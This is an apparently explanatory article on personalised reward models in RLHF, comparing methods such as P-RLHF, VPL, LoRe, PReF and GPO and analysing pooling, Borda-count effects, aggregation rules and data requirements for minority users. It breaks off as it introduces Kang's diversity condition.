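# Personalised reward models in RLHF: fairness to minority users, training stability and the effect of disagreement

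## How reward models are trained and fitted to one user

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score meant to predict how much people would like the answer. Chatbot developers use these scores to tune language models in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Standard RLHF uses one reward model for all users, trained on the pooled judgements of many people. In recent years researchers have also built personalised reward models, which can give the same answer different scores for different users.

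A shared reward model gives each reply one score, even when users disagree about which reply is better. For example, Ana and Ben both ask a chatbot how a heat pump works. Ana prefers a two-sentence reply, and Ben prefers a full page on compressors and refrigerants. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) opens with much the same case. Whichever reply scores higher, the scores are wrong for one of the two users, and equal scores help neither. Collecting more data does not fix this, because the score does not depend on who is reading.

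### From preference pairs to a tuned model

RLHF begins with a language model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. The prompt, the two answers and the pick make up a preference pair (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024, *MaxMin-RLHF*). A reward model often needs thousands to hundreds of thousands of these pairs, according to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025).

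The next step is to fit the reward model, and for that researchers need a rule that connects scores to picks. Nearly everyone in this field uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

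where $\sigma$, the logistic function, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the short reply about heat pumps scores 2.7 and the page scores 1.3. The difference is 1.4, and $1/(1+e^{-1.4})$ is about 0.80, so the model predicts that a person picks the short reply 80% of the time. A difference of 0 means 50%, and a difference of 3 means 95%. Only the difference counts: scores of 102.7 and 101.3 would give the same 80%.

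Training adjusts the network so that the picks people really made come out as probable as possible. In practice it minimises the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

averaged over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the answer the person preferred and $y^-$ the other one. With the scores above, Ana's pick of the short reply costs $-\ln 0.802$, about 0.22. Ben's pick of the page costs $-\ln 0.198$, about 1.62. The average is 0.92. Had both replies scored the same, each pick would have cost 0.69, which is a lower average. So if the data hold one Ana for every Ben, training pushes the two scores together. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe the same thing for a user who likes formal answers and a user who likes casual ones. With seven Bens for every three Anas, the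 loss is lowest when the predicted probability of the page is 70%, which is a score difference of 0.85 in the page's favour.

The last step tunes the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score of the answers the policy generates. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the language model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A reward model is only an approximation, so without the penalty the policy can produce text that scores well but that nobody likes.

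A policy tuned on the seven-to-three scores will lean towards full pages for every user, including Ana. Chakraborty and colleagues produced this outcome with film reviews, using data in which a majority preferred positive reviews regardless of length and a minority preferred concise reviews regardless of sentiment. The tuned model wrote very positive text but did not keep it concise.

Two shortcuts are common in this literature. In best-of-N sampling, the unchanged language model generates N answers, and the user sees the one the reward model scores highest. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. The tuned policy still implies a score for each answer, based on how much more probable it makes that answer than $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ did.

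### Adding the user to the score

Standard practice throws away the information that personalisation needs. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, point out that developers usually merge the annotators' labels, for instance by majority vote, before they train anything. A personalised dataset keeps one more entry in each record, the user $u$ who made the pick. The score becomes $r(x, y, u)$ and the loss becomes

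$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,u) - r(x,y^-,u)\big)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula is unchanged, but the short reply can now score higher than the page-long one for Ana and lower for Ben.

This leaves open how the model takes the user into account. The crudest way is to put a user number in front of the prompt and train as usual, which Dong and colleagues include as a baseline. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts the more serious proposals into two families. Some methods give a shared network an extra input about the user, such as a description, earlier choices or a learned vector. Others give each user their own trainable parameters, from a few weights to a whole model.

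A personalised score affects the output only when a system uses it to select or generate text. Best-of-N keeps costs low because one language model can serve everybody, and only the choice among its N answers differs by user. Poddar and colleagues instead train a policy that takes the user's vector as an input. Shenfeld and colleagues steer an unchanged language model towards the user's score while it writes. Training a separate policy for every user is possible in principle but usually too expensive.

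### One reward model per user

An individual reward model is trained on only one person's preference pairs. Users share only the pretrained language model from which each training run starts, which was the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 in the experiments of Dong and colleagues. Other users' preferences don't affect the model, so a majority can't outvote the person it is trained for. With enough data, this should in theory give the best possible fit.

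Fitting a reward model to one user usually takes thousands of data points from that user, according to Shenfeld and colleagues, but real people supply far fewer. PRISM is a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers during live conversations. Lee and colleagues count an average of 5.7 conversations per user. A large network trained on so few choices tends to overfit, which means it memorises chance details of the pairs it has seen and predicts choices between new ones badly.

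Training a separate model for each user can take an impractical amount of computing. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) compared several methods on individual survey respondents, about a thousand people over 15 topics, but for this reason ran the one-model-per-person baselines on only one topic.

Dong and colleagues tried two stopgaps for new users with only 30, 100 or 300 preference pairs. The first uses the trained reward model of the existing user whose choices look most similar to the new user's. The second trains the shared reward model a little further on the new user's pairs.

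### P-RLHF: a learned vector for each user

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, keep one network for everybody and store a small block of numbers per user. Their method, P-RLHF, builds user $u$'s vector from two parts:

$$e_u = e_0 + o_u$$

Here $e_0$ is common to all users and $o_u$ is the personal offset. The user's vector enters the network as a "soft prompt", a few artificial words placed before the real text. These words are not in the model's vocabulary, and training sets their values. The vector can instead serve as the network's last layer, which turns its internal representation of an answer into a score.

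The loss has two terms:

$$-\alpha \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,u) - r(x,y^-,u)\big) - (1-\alpha)\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,u_0) - r(x,y^-,u_0)\big)$$

Each preference pair therefore enters the loss twice. The first term attributes the pick to Ana, and the second attributes it to the anonymous user $u_0$, whose vector is $e_0$ alone, so the second term is the loss of a shared reward model. The constant $\alpha$ divides the weight between the two terms, and Li and colleagues mostly set it to 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$ the second term vanishes, and nothing trains the network to give sensible scores for users who are not in the training data.

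A new user gets that anonymous vector. Until the developers retrain, the method therefore serves them roughly as a shared reward model would, unless they supply a written description of themselves, which it also accepts. It is less clear how many comparisons a known user must contribute. Li and colleagues used both a dataset in which ten annotators had supplied about 23,000 comparisons in total and PRISM, which has far fewer per user. For large populations, they also offer a variant that makes each user's vector a weighted mix of a smaller set of shared vectors (10 or 100 for PRISM), so that people with similar tastes can pool their evidence.

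In one experiment, they took the ten annotators who had labelled the most examples in a collection of Reddit summaries and replaced their choices, so that seven always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. Like most of their tests, this one used the DPO form of the method, which has the same two-term structure. The tuned model wrote long summaries for the seven, but for the three it ended the text immediately and wrote nothing. With the anonymous vector, it wrote summaries about as long as those from ordinary DPO.

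Li and colleagues count the empty summaries as the ideal outcome, and under the formula they are. If a user always picks the shorter text, no finite score difference is large enough to explain it, and a summary of zero words gets the highest score. However, a person who likes short summaries is unlikely to be pleased with a blank one. The experiment shows that the user vector can represent a preference opposed to the majority's, but not that the resulting text is useful to anyone.

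### VPL: a vector computed from a few choices

P-RLHF has to train a vector for each user, whereas variational preference learning (VPL), Poddar and colleagues' method, trains a second network to compute each user's vector.

1. Take a handful of preference pairs from the same user. A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, turns each prompt-and-answer text into a list of numbers.
2. An encoder network reads the whole handful and outputs a probability distribution over a hidden vector $z$, with a mean and a spread. A wide spread signals that these picks leave the user's tastes uncertain.
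3. Draw one $z$ from that distribution.
4. A decoder network, which is the reward model proper, takes $z$ together with a new answer and returns the score $r(x, y, z)$.

Encoder and decoder train together. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C_u)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

where $C_u$ is the user's handful of pairs, $q$ is the encoder's output and $p$ is a standard distribution that the developers fix beforehand. The first term is the Bradley–Terry fit again. The second penalises the encoder for placing a user far from the standard distribution. It keeps users close together in one region, so that a newcomer's vector is likely to land where the decoder has had some practice. The penalty has a cost as well. If it wins outright, every user gets the same distribution and the decoder learns to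 do without $z$, a failure called posterior collapse.

All users share the same trained parts and contribute only the pairs that the encoder reads, so adding a new user requires no training. Poddar and colleagues imagine a new user answering two to eight survey questions from a fixed list before the encoder computes $z$. The spread of the distribution also helps in choosing the questions. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions with the most expected information gave the same performance with half as many questions.

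These small numbers come from language experiments in which the simulated users were of two or four types, and it doesn't take many answers to tell two types apart. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested VPL with a thousand simulated users and with hundreds of real ones. They argue that VPL needs much more data from each person, and they found that its hidden vectors barely changed when they supplied more examples.

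VPL uses one network to score answers for many people, but preference pairs don't determine the level of a score. Poddar and colleagues found that the learned scores were on very different scales for different values of $z$, which harms a policy that must learn from all of them at once. They replace the raw score with the average probability that an answer would beat other answers in the data, which lies between 0 and 1 for every user.

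### LoRe and PReF: weighted sums of shared scores

Another group of methods assumes that tastes differ mainly in emphasis. A few scoring functions $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ are common to everybody, and each user has a weight for each:

$$r(x,y,u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{u,k}\, \phi_k(x,y)$$

Suppose there are two such functions, one rewarding brevity and the other detail. The short reply about heat pumps scores 3 on brevity and 0 on detail, and the page scores 1 and 4. Ana's weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so her scores are 2.7 for the short reply and 1.3 for the page. This is the same difference of 1.4 as before, so she picks the short reply with probability 80%. Ben's weights are 0.2 and 0.8, so his scores are 0.6 and 3.4, and he picks the page with probability 94%. Ana and Ben share the same functions and differ only in their two weights.

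In real systems, the functions are learned in training rather than written by hand, and they have no names. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to suggest a label for each function based on its highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". The idea of learning such functions comes from recommender systems, which fill in a huge table of users' film ratings by assuming that a few hidden factors explain them. Mathematicians call such a table low-rank.

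In LoRe, Bose and colleagues' version, the functions are a single trainable layer on top of an existing, frozen reward model. The functions and weights train together on the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss is averaged over each user's pairs and then summed across users, so a user who labelled a thousand pairs has no more influence on the shared functions than one who labelled ten. For a new user, the functions stay fixed and only the weights train. In their tests, simulated users in the main training supplied 45 pairs each, and those added later supplied 9 each. In PRISM, users in both groups had about four pairs each.

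PReF, the version by Shenfeld and colleagues, instead requires several people to have judged the same preference pairs, because it starts from a table of users against pairs. Most public datasets lack this overlap. In PRISM, every participant held their own conversations, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add judgements by a language model playing the participants, 50 for each prompt. The starting values for the functions and weights come from a standard decomposition of the table. A penalty keeps the weights small, because many combinations of functions and weights fit the same data equally well.

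PReF then chooses its questions for a new user one at a time. Each question asks about the pair of responses for which the current estimated weights leave the user's preference most uncertain, and 10 to 20 answers are enough to estimate the weights well. With random questions, it took more than 40 answers to match the results from 15 chosen ones. Adding more shared functions describes users in finer detail but requires more answers from each. On the PRISM data, with 40 answers per user, using more than six functions brought little improvement.

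LoRe's weights cannot be negative and must sum to one, whereas PReF allows negative weights. This small difference could matter for unusual users. With only a function that rewards length, LoRe cannot describe Ana, so it needs a second function that rewards brevity. PReF can use the one function for both her and Ben. Neither version can learn a taste that no combination of the shared functions can express, however many questions the user answers.

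Two newer methods keep the weighted sum but set the weights differently. Lee and colleagues use an encoder, as in VPL, to compute a new user's weights in a single pass. Cai and colleagues train the weights' starting values so that a new user needs only a few adjustment steps. They also give extra emphasis during training to users whose preferences are hard to learn.

### GPO: a predictor trained across many groups

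Group preference optimization (GPO), by Zhao and colleagues, trains a separate transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict a group's preferences from a few examples. A group can be a country, a demographic category or one person. The developers pick a training group, split its recorded preferences at random into examples and test items, and train the transformer to predict the test items from the examples. They repeat this many times with different groups. The sizes of the two parts vary at random, so the transformer learns to predict from few examples as well as from many. The order of the examples does not affect the prediction.

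In GPO, all groups share the whole trained network, and each group contributes only its examples. A new group supplies a few examples (15 or 20 in the original experiments), and the network's weights do not change. GPO resembles VPL in this respect, but it lacks VPL's explicit user vector and penalty.

The original data came from multiple-choice opinion surveys, in which a group's preference for an option was the share of its members who chose it. This differs considerably from picking the better of two chatbot answers. Zhao and colleagues say the method extends to pairs of answers, and Dong and colleagues later used it on them, with 30 to 300 pairs for each new user.

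### One reward model per group

A compromise between training one reward model for all users and one for each user is to sort users into groups and train a reward model for each group. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) argues for this approach on the grounds that a model per user is impractical and a single model is not optimal.

The groups may follow known traits such as age or country, or they may be inferred from the preference data. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) fits K reward models, assigns each user to the one that makes that user's recorded choices most probable, and then trains a separate policy for each group. Chakraborty and colleagues also infer groups from the data, using expectation-maximisation, which alternates between sorting users into groups and refitting the reward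 models. But they train a single policy for all users, chosen so that the worst-served group does as well as possible.

Members of a group share one reward model, which ignores their remaining differences. Each member needs to provide less data than an individual reward model would require, because the shared model trains on the whole group's preference pairs, but a small group still has few pairs in total. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) criticises the design of Chakraborty and colleagues for assuming that groups have nothing in common, and adds a component that extracts text features for all groups together. A new user needs to make only enough choices to show which group's model fits best, or none if a known trait identifies the group.

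### Memories and prompts leave the reward model alone

A much simpler way to give Ana short answers is to change the prompt. The chatbot can store a note that she likes brevity (a memory or custom instruction) and put it before every prompt. It can also insert a few of her earlier choices as examples (few-shot prompting). The policy then receives different text for Ana than for Ben, so its output changes, but its weights and the reward model stay the same.

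A reward model is personalised if it scores the same answer to the same prompt differently for different users. Saving a note about Ana in a chatbot's memory does not change these scores. The chatbot was trained before she started using it, most likely with a reward model shared by all users. If she deletes the note, she gets the same chatbot as everyone else.

The soft prompt in P-RLHF comes before the text, as a written note would, but its values are learned from preference pairs and people can't read or write them. GPO and few-shot prompting both take a user's examples as input. According to Zhao and colleagues, the difference is that few-shot prompting uses an ordinary language model without further training and needs examples of the desired text, whereas GPO trains a separate predictor and needs only preferences. Dong and colleagues also tested a borderline method that retrieves the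 three most relevant of a user's past preference pairs, puts them in a language model's prompt and asks the model which of two new answers the user would pick. This method predicts one user's preferences without any training on preferences.

A note contains what a user has put into words. Preference pairs can also reveal tastes the user never stated, which is Li and colleagues' main argument for training on them. But a note works from the first message, and the user can inspect it. A developer can also combine the two approaches.

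### Fairness, stability and disagreement

Each of these methods makes a bet about what people have in common, and three questions follow.

One question about fairness is who gains and who loses when the scorer is personal. A minority user, meaning someone whose preferences are rare in the training data whatever their demographic group, has the most to gain from leaving a pooled scorer, but also depends most on the parts that stay shared. If nearly everyone whose data trained LoRe's functions or VPL's encoder had different preferences, those parts may be unable to represent this user well. Researchers mostly judge who gains and who loses by accuracy, the share of a user's unseen preference pairs on which the preferred answer gets the higher score.

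Another question, about stability, is whether training a personalised reward model still reaches a similar result each time, and whether that result really differs between users. A shared reward model fits one function to a large dataset. Personalised models also fit user vectors, encoders or weights, often from a few choices per person, and several need special starting values or penalties to train properly.

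The last question is how much users must disagree before a personalised reward model is worth using. If Ana and Ben always picked the same answer, a shared scorer would serve both, and splitting the data would only leave each person's scorer with less to train on. A shared scorer could be right for at most one of them if they always picked opposite answers. Real users fall somewhere between these extremes.

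## What mathematics says about pooling and separating preferences

People don't pick the same way every time, so a realistic version of the seven-to-three split needs some noise. Suppose a chatbot can reply to a prompt with answer A or answer B, and 70% of users prefer A while 30% prefer B. Each user picks their preferred answer with probability 0.9.

### One score for a divided population

Of the pooled picks, the share that goes to A is

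$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.66$$

A shared reward model therefore learns to predict A with probability 0.66. This requires a score difference of $\ln(0.66/0.34)$, which is coincidentally also about 0.66.

The pooled value matches neither group: it is 0.24 away from the majority's true probability and 0.56 away from the minority's. In general, if a share $m$ of users belongs to the majority and the two groups' probabilities differ by $g$, the pooled value lies $(1-m)g$ from the majority and $mg$ from the minority. Li and colleagues prove as a lemma that the smaller group is farther from the pooled value and that its distance grows as the majority grows. If the majority made up 90% of users, the distances would be 0.08 and 0.72.

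Li and colleagues trace the problem to an unstated assumption of standard training, which they call preference uniformity. It holds that, for a given prompt and pair of answers, the probability of choosing each answer is the same for everyone. They find this reasonable for factuality and safety but not for matters such as style.

They also prove that the pooled prediction for a pair equals the share of recorded picks, and they call this majority voting. The name fits the tuned policy better than the score. A prediction of 0.66 still carries some trace of the minority, and most of that trace disappears in the last step of RLHF. The policy that maximises average score minus the KL penalty has a known form:

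$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the original language model writes A and B equally often, tuning it on this score with a penalty strength of $\beta = 1$ makes it produce A 66% of the time. Weakening the penalty to $\beta = 0.1$ raises this to 99.9%, so almost every user gets A.

The shared scorer predicts 90% of the majority's picks correctly and 10% of the minority's, or 66% overall. A scorer given each user's group would predict 90% correctly for both. No scorer could do better, because users don't always make the same choice. But the pooled picks would look the same if every user weakly preferred A and picked it 66% of the time. In that population, a personalised reward model would be no more accurate than a shared one. Distinguishing the two populations requires records of which user made each pick.

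### Pooled training as an election

With two answers, the one with more picks gets the higher score. With three or more, pooled training can rank them in a surprising order. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what they call hidden context, meaning anything that influences a pick but is not an input to the reward model. The identity of the person picking is one example. They proved that Bradley–Terry training on such data ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. The Borda count of an answer is its average probability of winning against the answers in the set:

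$$\mathrm{BC}(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|} \sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y \succ y')$$

where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of answers and an answer counts as beating itself half the time. The reason is fairly simple. At the lowest point of the loss, the scores predict the correct total number of wins for each answer. An answer with more wins in total therefore needs a higher score, no matter which rivals it beat. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to assign any scores.

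The numbers below come from one of their proofs, but the scenario is invented. Users ask for help with a calculation, and each always picks the answer worth more to them.

| Answer | Worth to users | Average worth | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, a Python script | 10 to 60% of users, 0 to 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| Y, an explanation in words | 3 to 90%, 1 to 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| Z, a link to a calculator | 2 to everybody | 2 | 0.33 |

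The 10% who get little from Y are among those who get nothing from X. So 60% of picks favour X over Y, 60% favour X over Z, and 90% favour Y over Z. X has the highest average worth and wins both of its contests. But fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these data gives Y the highest score, because Y wins so heavily against Z. The scores are about 1.17 for Y, 1.03 for X and 0 for Z, so the model predicts that X beats Y 46% of the time, when the true figure is 60%.

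In voting theory, a Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option head-to-head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that reward models trained this way inherit a known flaw of Borda count, which does not reliably choose the Condorcet winner.

In real RLHF, a language model writes the answers and produces some kinds more often than others, so the pairs are not uniformly random. The Borda count then weights each rival by how often it appears, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) analyses this version. If X and Y are equally common and Z makes up less than a quarter of the answers, X wins. A developer can therefore change the winner by changing the model that writes the candidates, even though no user has changed their mind.

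A personalised scorer would give X to 60% of users, Y to 30% and Z to 10%, for an average worth of 7.1. The pooled scorer gives everybody Y, for an average of 2.8. Giving everybody X would average 6. In this example, 3.2 of the 4.3 points lost come from how pooled training counts picks, and only 1.1 come from serving everybody the same answer.

### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in users' personal rankings. A user who desperately needs an answer therefore counts the same as one who slightly prefers it, if both rank it first. In their example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students with low incomes and −1 to the others, who find it annoying,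 its average value is +1.2. But 80% of choices go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

Borda count agrees with average worth when users' deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. X breaks this condition because it splits users by 10 points, while Z doesn't split them at all. Ignoring strength of preference also has an advantage, since a rule that gave it full weight would cater to whoever holds the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous.

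No algorithm can, in general, recover the average worth of an answer from users' pooled picks, and an example with two answers proves it. Suppose the first answer is worth 0 to everybody. In one population, the second answer is worth 3 to half the users and −1 to the rest, so its average worth is 1 and it is the better answer on average. In another population, it is worth 1 to half the users and −3 to the rest, so its average worth is −1 and it is the worse answer on average. In both populations, half the picks go to each answer, so no algorithm can tell the populations apart from the picks.

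This proof depends on users who never waver. If they picked with Bradley–Terry noise, the answer would win 61% of picks in the first population and 39% in the second, and pooled data would point the right way. *Distortion of AI Alignment* puts a limit on the damage for users of this kind. Let worth run from 0 to 1, and let $s$ be the log-odds that a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0. The best achievable average worth is then at most

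$$\left(\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}\right)^2$$

times the average worth of the Borda winner. This factor is 1.17 for $s = 1$ and about 6.4 for $s = 5$. Without the noise there is no limit at all. Oddly, then, a shared reward model loses less, in the worst case, when its users are inconsistent.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also offer a partial remedy that doesn't require knowing which person made which choice. Their reward model outputs a distribution of scores for each answer, which is wide where hidden context matters. They tested it on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, with half of the labels redone so that the prompt didn't reveal which of the two criteria had been used. An ordinary reward model trained on this mixture preferred the harmful reply for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Ranking replies by the bottom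 1% of their score distribution lowered this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. A developer can use such a model to avoid answers that divide people, but not to give each group the answer it prefers, because the model takes no input about the user.

### Combining separate scores into one policy

Many developers will want a single policy whatever the reward models look like. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, by Park, Liu and colleagues, describes a way to get one without pooling the picks. The developer estimates each user's scores $r_1, \dots, r_N$ separately and then combines them:

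$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1, \dots, r_N) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the formula becomes the plain average. Very large values of $\alpha$ give the score of the best-off user, and very negative values give the score of the worst-off user, which is the rule in Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF.

In the 70/30 population, a majority user scores A at 1.1 and B at −1.1, and a minority user does the reverse. Add a compromise answer C that everybody scores at 0. The average rule gives A 0.44, C 0 and B −0.44, so A wins. At $\alpha = -1$, A drops to −0.13 and C wins. C also wins under the worst-off rule, where A and B both get −1.1. Park and colleagues derive the family of rules from six axioms of social choice theory, but the axioms do not settle $\alpha$, so someone has to choose how much the worst-off should count.

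Adding up scores from different people is also a problem because a Bradley–Terry score reflects how consistently a user picks. A careful user therefore gets larger scores than a distracted one and has more influence on the average, even if both care equally.

### Users who misreport

Whenever many people's choices determine one policy, some of them can gain by lying about their preferences. In the example with the Python script, X's supporters can claim to prefer the link to the explanation. Each such claim takes a win away from Y, and once more than 10% of all users do this, X has the highest Borda count.

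Rules that protect the worst-off can be even easier to manipulate. Park and colleagues give an example in which users report probabilities instead of choosing an answer. One user puts the probability of the first answer at 0.6, and everybody else puts it at 0.2. The rule takes the lowest figure reported for each answer, here 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales them to sum to one, which gives the first answer 1/3. If the lone user instead reports 13/15, the lowest figures become 0.2 and 2/15, and the first answer gets 0.6, which is what that user wanted. This works however many other users there are. With a plain average of ten reports, the same user could move the result from 0.24 to at most 0.28.

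Park and colleagues would charge each user for the harm that user's report does to everyone else, as in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. The charge is the others' total distance from the combined result, minus the smallest total distance they could have had without this user. They prove that honesty is then each user's best choice, whatever the others report. They imagine a government collecting the charge as a tax, or AI companies building it into annotators' pay. Neither seems likely for ordinary chatbot users who click on the better of two replies.

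Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a solution without payments. They show that a single strategic person can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody really cares about. They also prove that, with $k$ people, a method that never rewards lying can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the best achievable average satisfaction. This follows from a classic voting theorem, which states that such a rule must either follow one fixed voter's preferences or choose between two fixed options.

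Their compromise estimates each person's weights on a set of features and takes the median of each weight, with a cautious allowance for estimation error. Someone who lies about their preferences can't move a median very far, and the remaining incentive to lie shrinks as more data are collected. But a median is worse than an average for minority users. In the 70/30 population, the median user belongs to the majority, so A leads B by the majority's full 2.2 points, compared with 0.88 under the average rule.

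An individual reward model mostly removes the motive to misreport preferences, since a user who lies to it worsens only the answers they receive. Methods that share parts across users fall between individual and pooled models, because each user's choices also help train functions that score answers for others.

### How many picks a separate model needs

The price of separation is data. Suppose a user chooses between A and B $n$ times and picks A with true probability $p$. The share of A among these picks is an estimate of $p$, with an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$. The pooled estimate comes from so many people that its random error is negligible, but it is off by the user's distance $d$ from the pool, for a squared error of $d^2$. The user's own picks give the better estimate when

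$$n > \frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

The table applies this to the pooled value of 0.66. It includes two users between the main groups, who are too rare to change the pooled value.

| User's true probability of picking A | Distance from pool | Own picks needed | Pool favours the right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.56 | 1 | No |
| 0.40 | 0.26 | 4 | No |
| 0.70 | 0.04 | 132 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 2 | Yes |

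After a single pick, a separate reward model serves a typical minority user better than the pooled one. The user at 0.70 needs 132 picks before a separate model is better, because the pooled model is already close to that user's preferences.

The last column matters if the aim is to serve the better answer rather than estimate a probability. The user at 0.90 needs only two picks for a better estimate than the pool's, but this doesn't improve the answer they get, because the pool already favours A. The pool always gives the user at 0.40 the wrong answer, while even one pick of their own is right 60% of the time. With two answers, only users on the other side of 0.5 from the pool can get better answers from a separate estimate, however far other users are from the pool.

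This calculation simplifies by treating one comparison as if the user repeated it many times. Real users see different prompts and answers each time, and a reward model has to generalise from them. The calculation also considers only the pool or the user's own picks, although a weighted mix of the two does better than either. For the user at 0.70 with 20 picks, the squared error is 0.0105 from their own picks, 0.0016 from the pool and 0.0014 from the best mix. To find that mix, a developer needs to know roughly how far from the pool a user is likely to be, which they can only estimate from other users. P-RLHF's user vector is a mix of this kind, combining a common part with a personal offset.

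A more general version of the trade-off comes from federated learning, in which many devices train models together without sharing their data. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) compares one pooled model with a separate model for each of $m$ users, who have $N$ data points in total. Let $R^2$ be the average squared distance between users' ideal parameters and the overall mean. Ignoring constant factors, the pooled model has an error of $1/N + R^2$, and the separate models have an error of $m/N$, the inverse of the number of data points per user. Pooling is therefore better when $R^2$ is below $m/N$, and separate models are better when it is above.

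Chen and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no in-between method beats the better of these two by more than a constant factor. They suggest training both and keeping whichever has the lower test error. They acknowledge, however, that a constant factor can be large in practice. The theorem also applies only to smooth, strongly convex losses, which large neural networks do not have.

The mathematical results distinguish the average error across users from the error for each user. This matters for minority users because a low average error guarantees very little for any one person. If 999 of 1,000 users have nearly identical preferences and the last user's are very different, the average distance between preferences is tiny. Pooling is then the best policy on average, but the last user gets a bad model.

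### Sharing features between users

The worst case in that theorem includes populations whose preferences have nothing in common except their distance from the mean. If users' preferences depend on the same few features, modelling each user separately takes far fewer weights. Park and colleagues analyse reward models of this kind, which have the same form as LoRe and PReF, with $k$ shared features and $k$ weights per user. Suppose a language model represents each answer as 4,096 numbers and there are 1,500 users. Separate linear scorers need 4,096 weights per user, about 6.1 million in total. With six shared features, the total is $4{,}096 \times 6 + 1{,}500 \times 6$, or about 34,000.

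Their bound on the resulting loss of reward has two main parts. The error in the shared features shrinks as the total number of picks from all users grows, while the error in a user's own weights shrinks only with that user's picks. Park and colleagues prove that the second part can't be avoided. In the worst case, the loss for a user with $n$ picks is at least $\sqrt{k/n}$, up to constants, however many other users there are. Halving this lower bound takes four times as many picks from that user.

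The bound also requires diversity among users, meaning their weight vectors must be spread fairly evenly over all $k$ directions. With six features and a thousand users of equal overall weight, an even spread would give each direction the weight of about 167 users. If only ten users care about some feature, the data contain little information about it, and the formal guarantee weakens for all users. In practice, the users most likely to get inaccurate reward models are those ten and any new users who share their taste.

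In Park and colleagues' clustering method, adding clusters reduces the disagreement within each cluster but leaves less data for each model. The 70/30 population is the ideal case, since two clusters remove all disagreement within clusters. Their guarantee for clustering improves more slowly with data than their guarantee for individual weights, partly because it has to hold for every possible assignment of users to clusters.

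A small experiment accompanies the proofs. It ran each method three times on data from the five most active annotators in a collection of Reddit summaries, with 5,373 comparisons each. On the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, both individual weights and two clusters predicted the annotators' choices better than a shared reward model, by a statistically significant margin. Part of the language model also had to be retrained, because weights on top of a frozen one did worse. This was not a hard test, though, because sharing features is mainly meant to help when data is scarce, and each annotator had thousands of comparisons.

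### Kang's diversity condition

Published comparisons of personalised and shared reward models conflict, and Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, looks for a mathematical explanation in the diversity of users. Rewards are again linear in a set of shared features, with separate weights for each user. In each round, a user arrives with a prompt, the current policy writes some answers, the user picks one, and the learner refits all features and weights. The learner is greedy, meaning it never tries out answers just to gain information.

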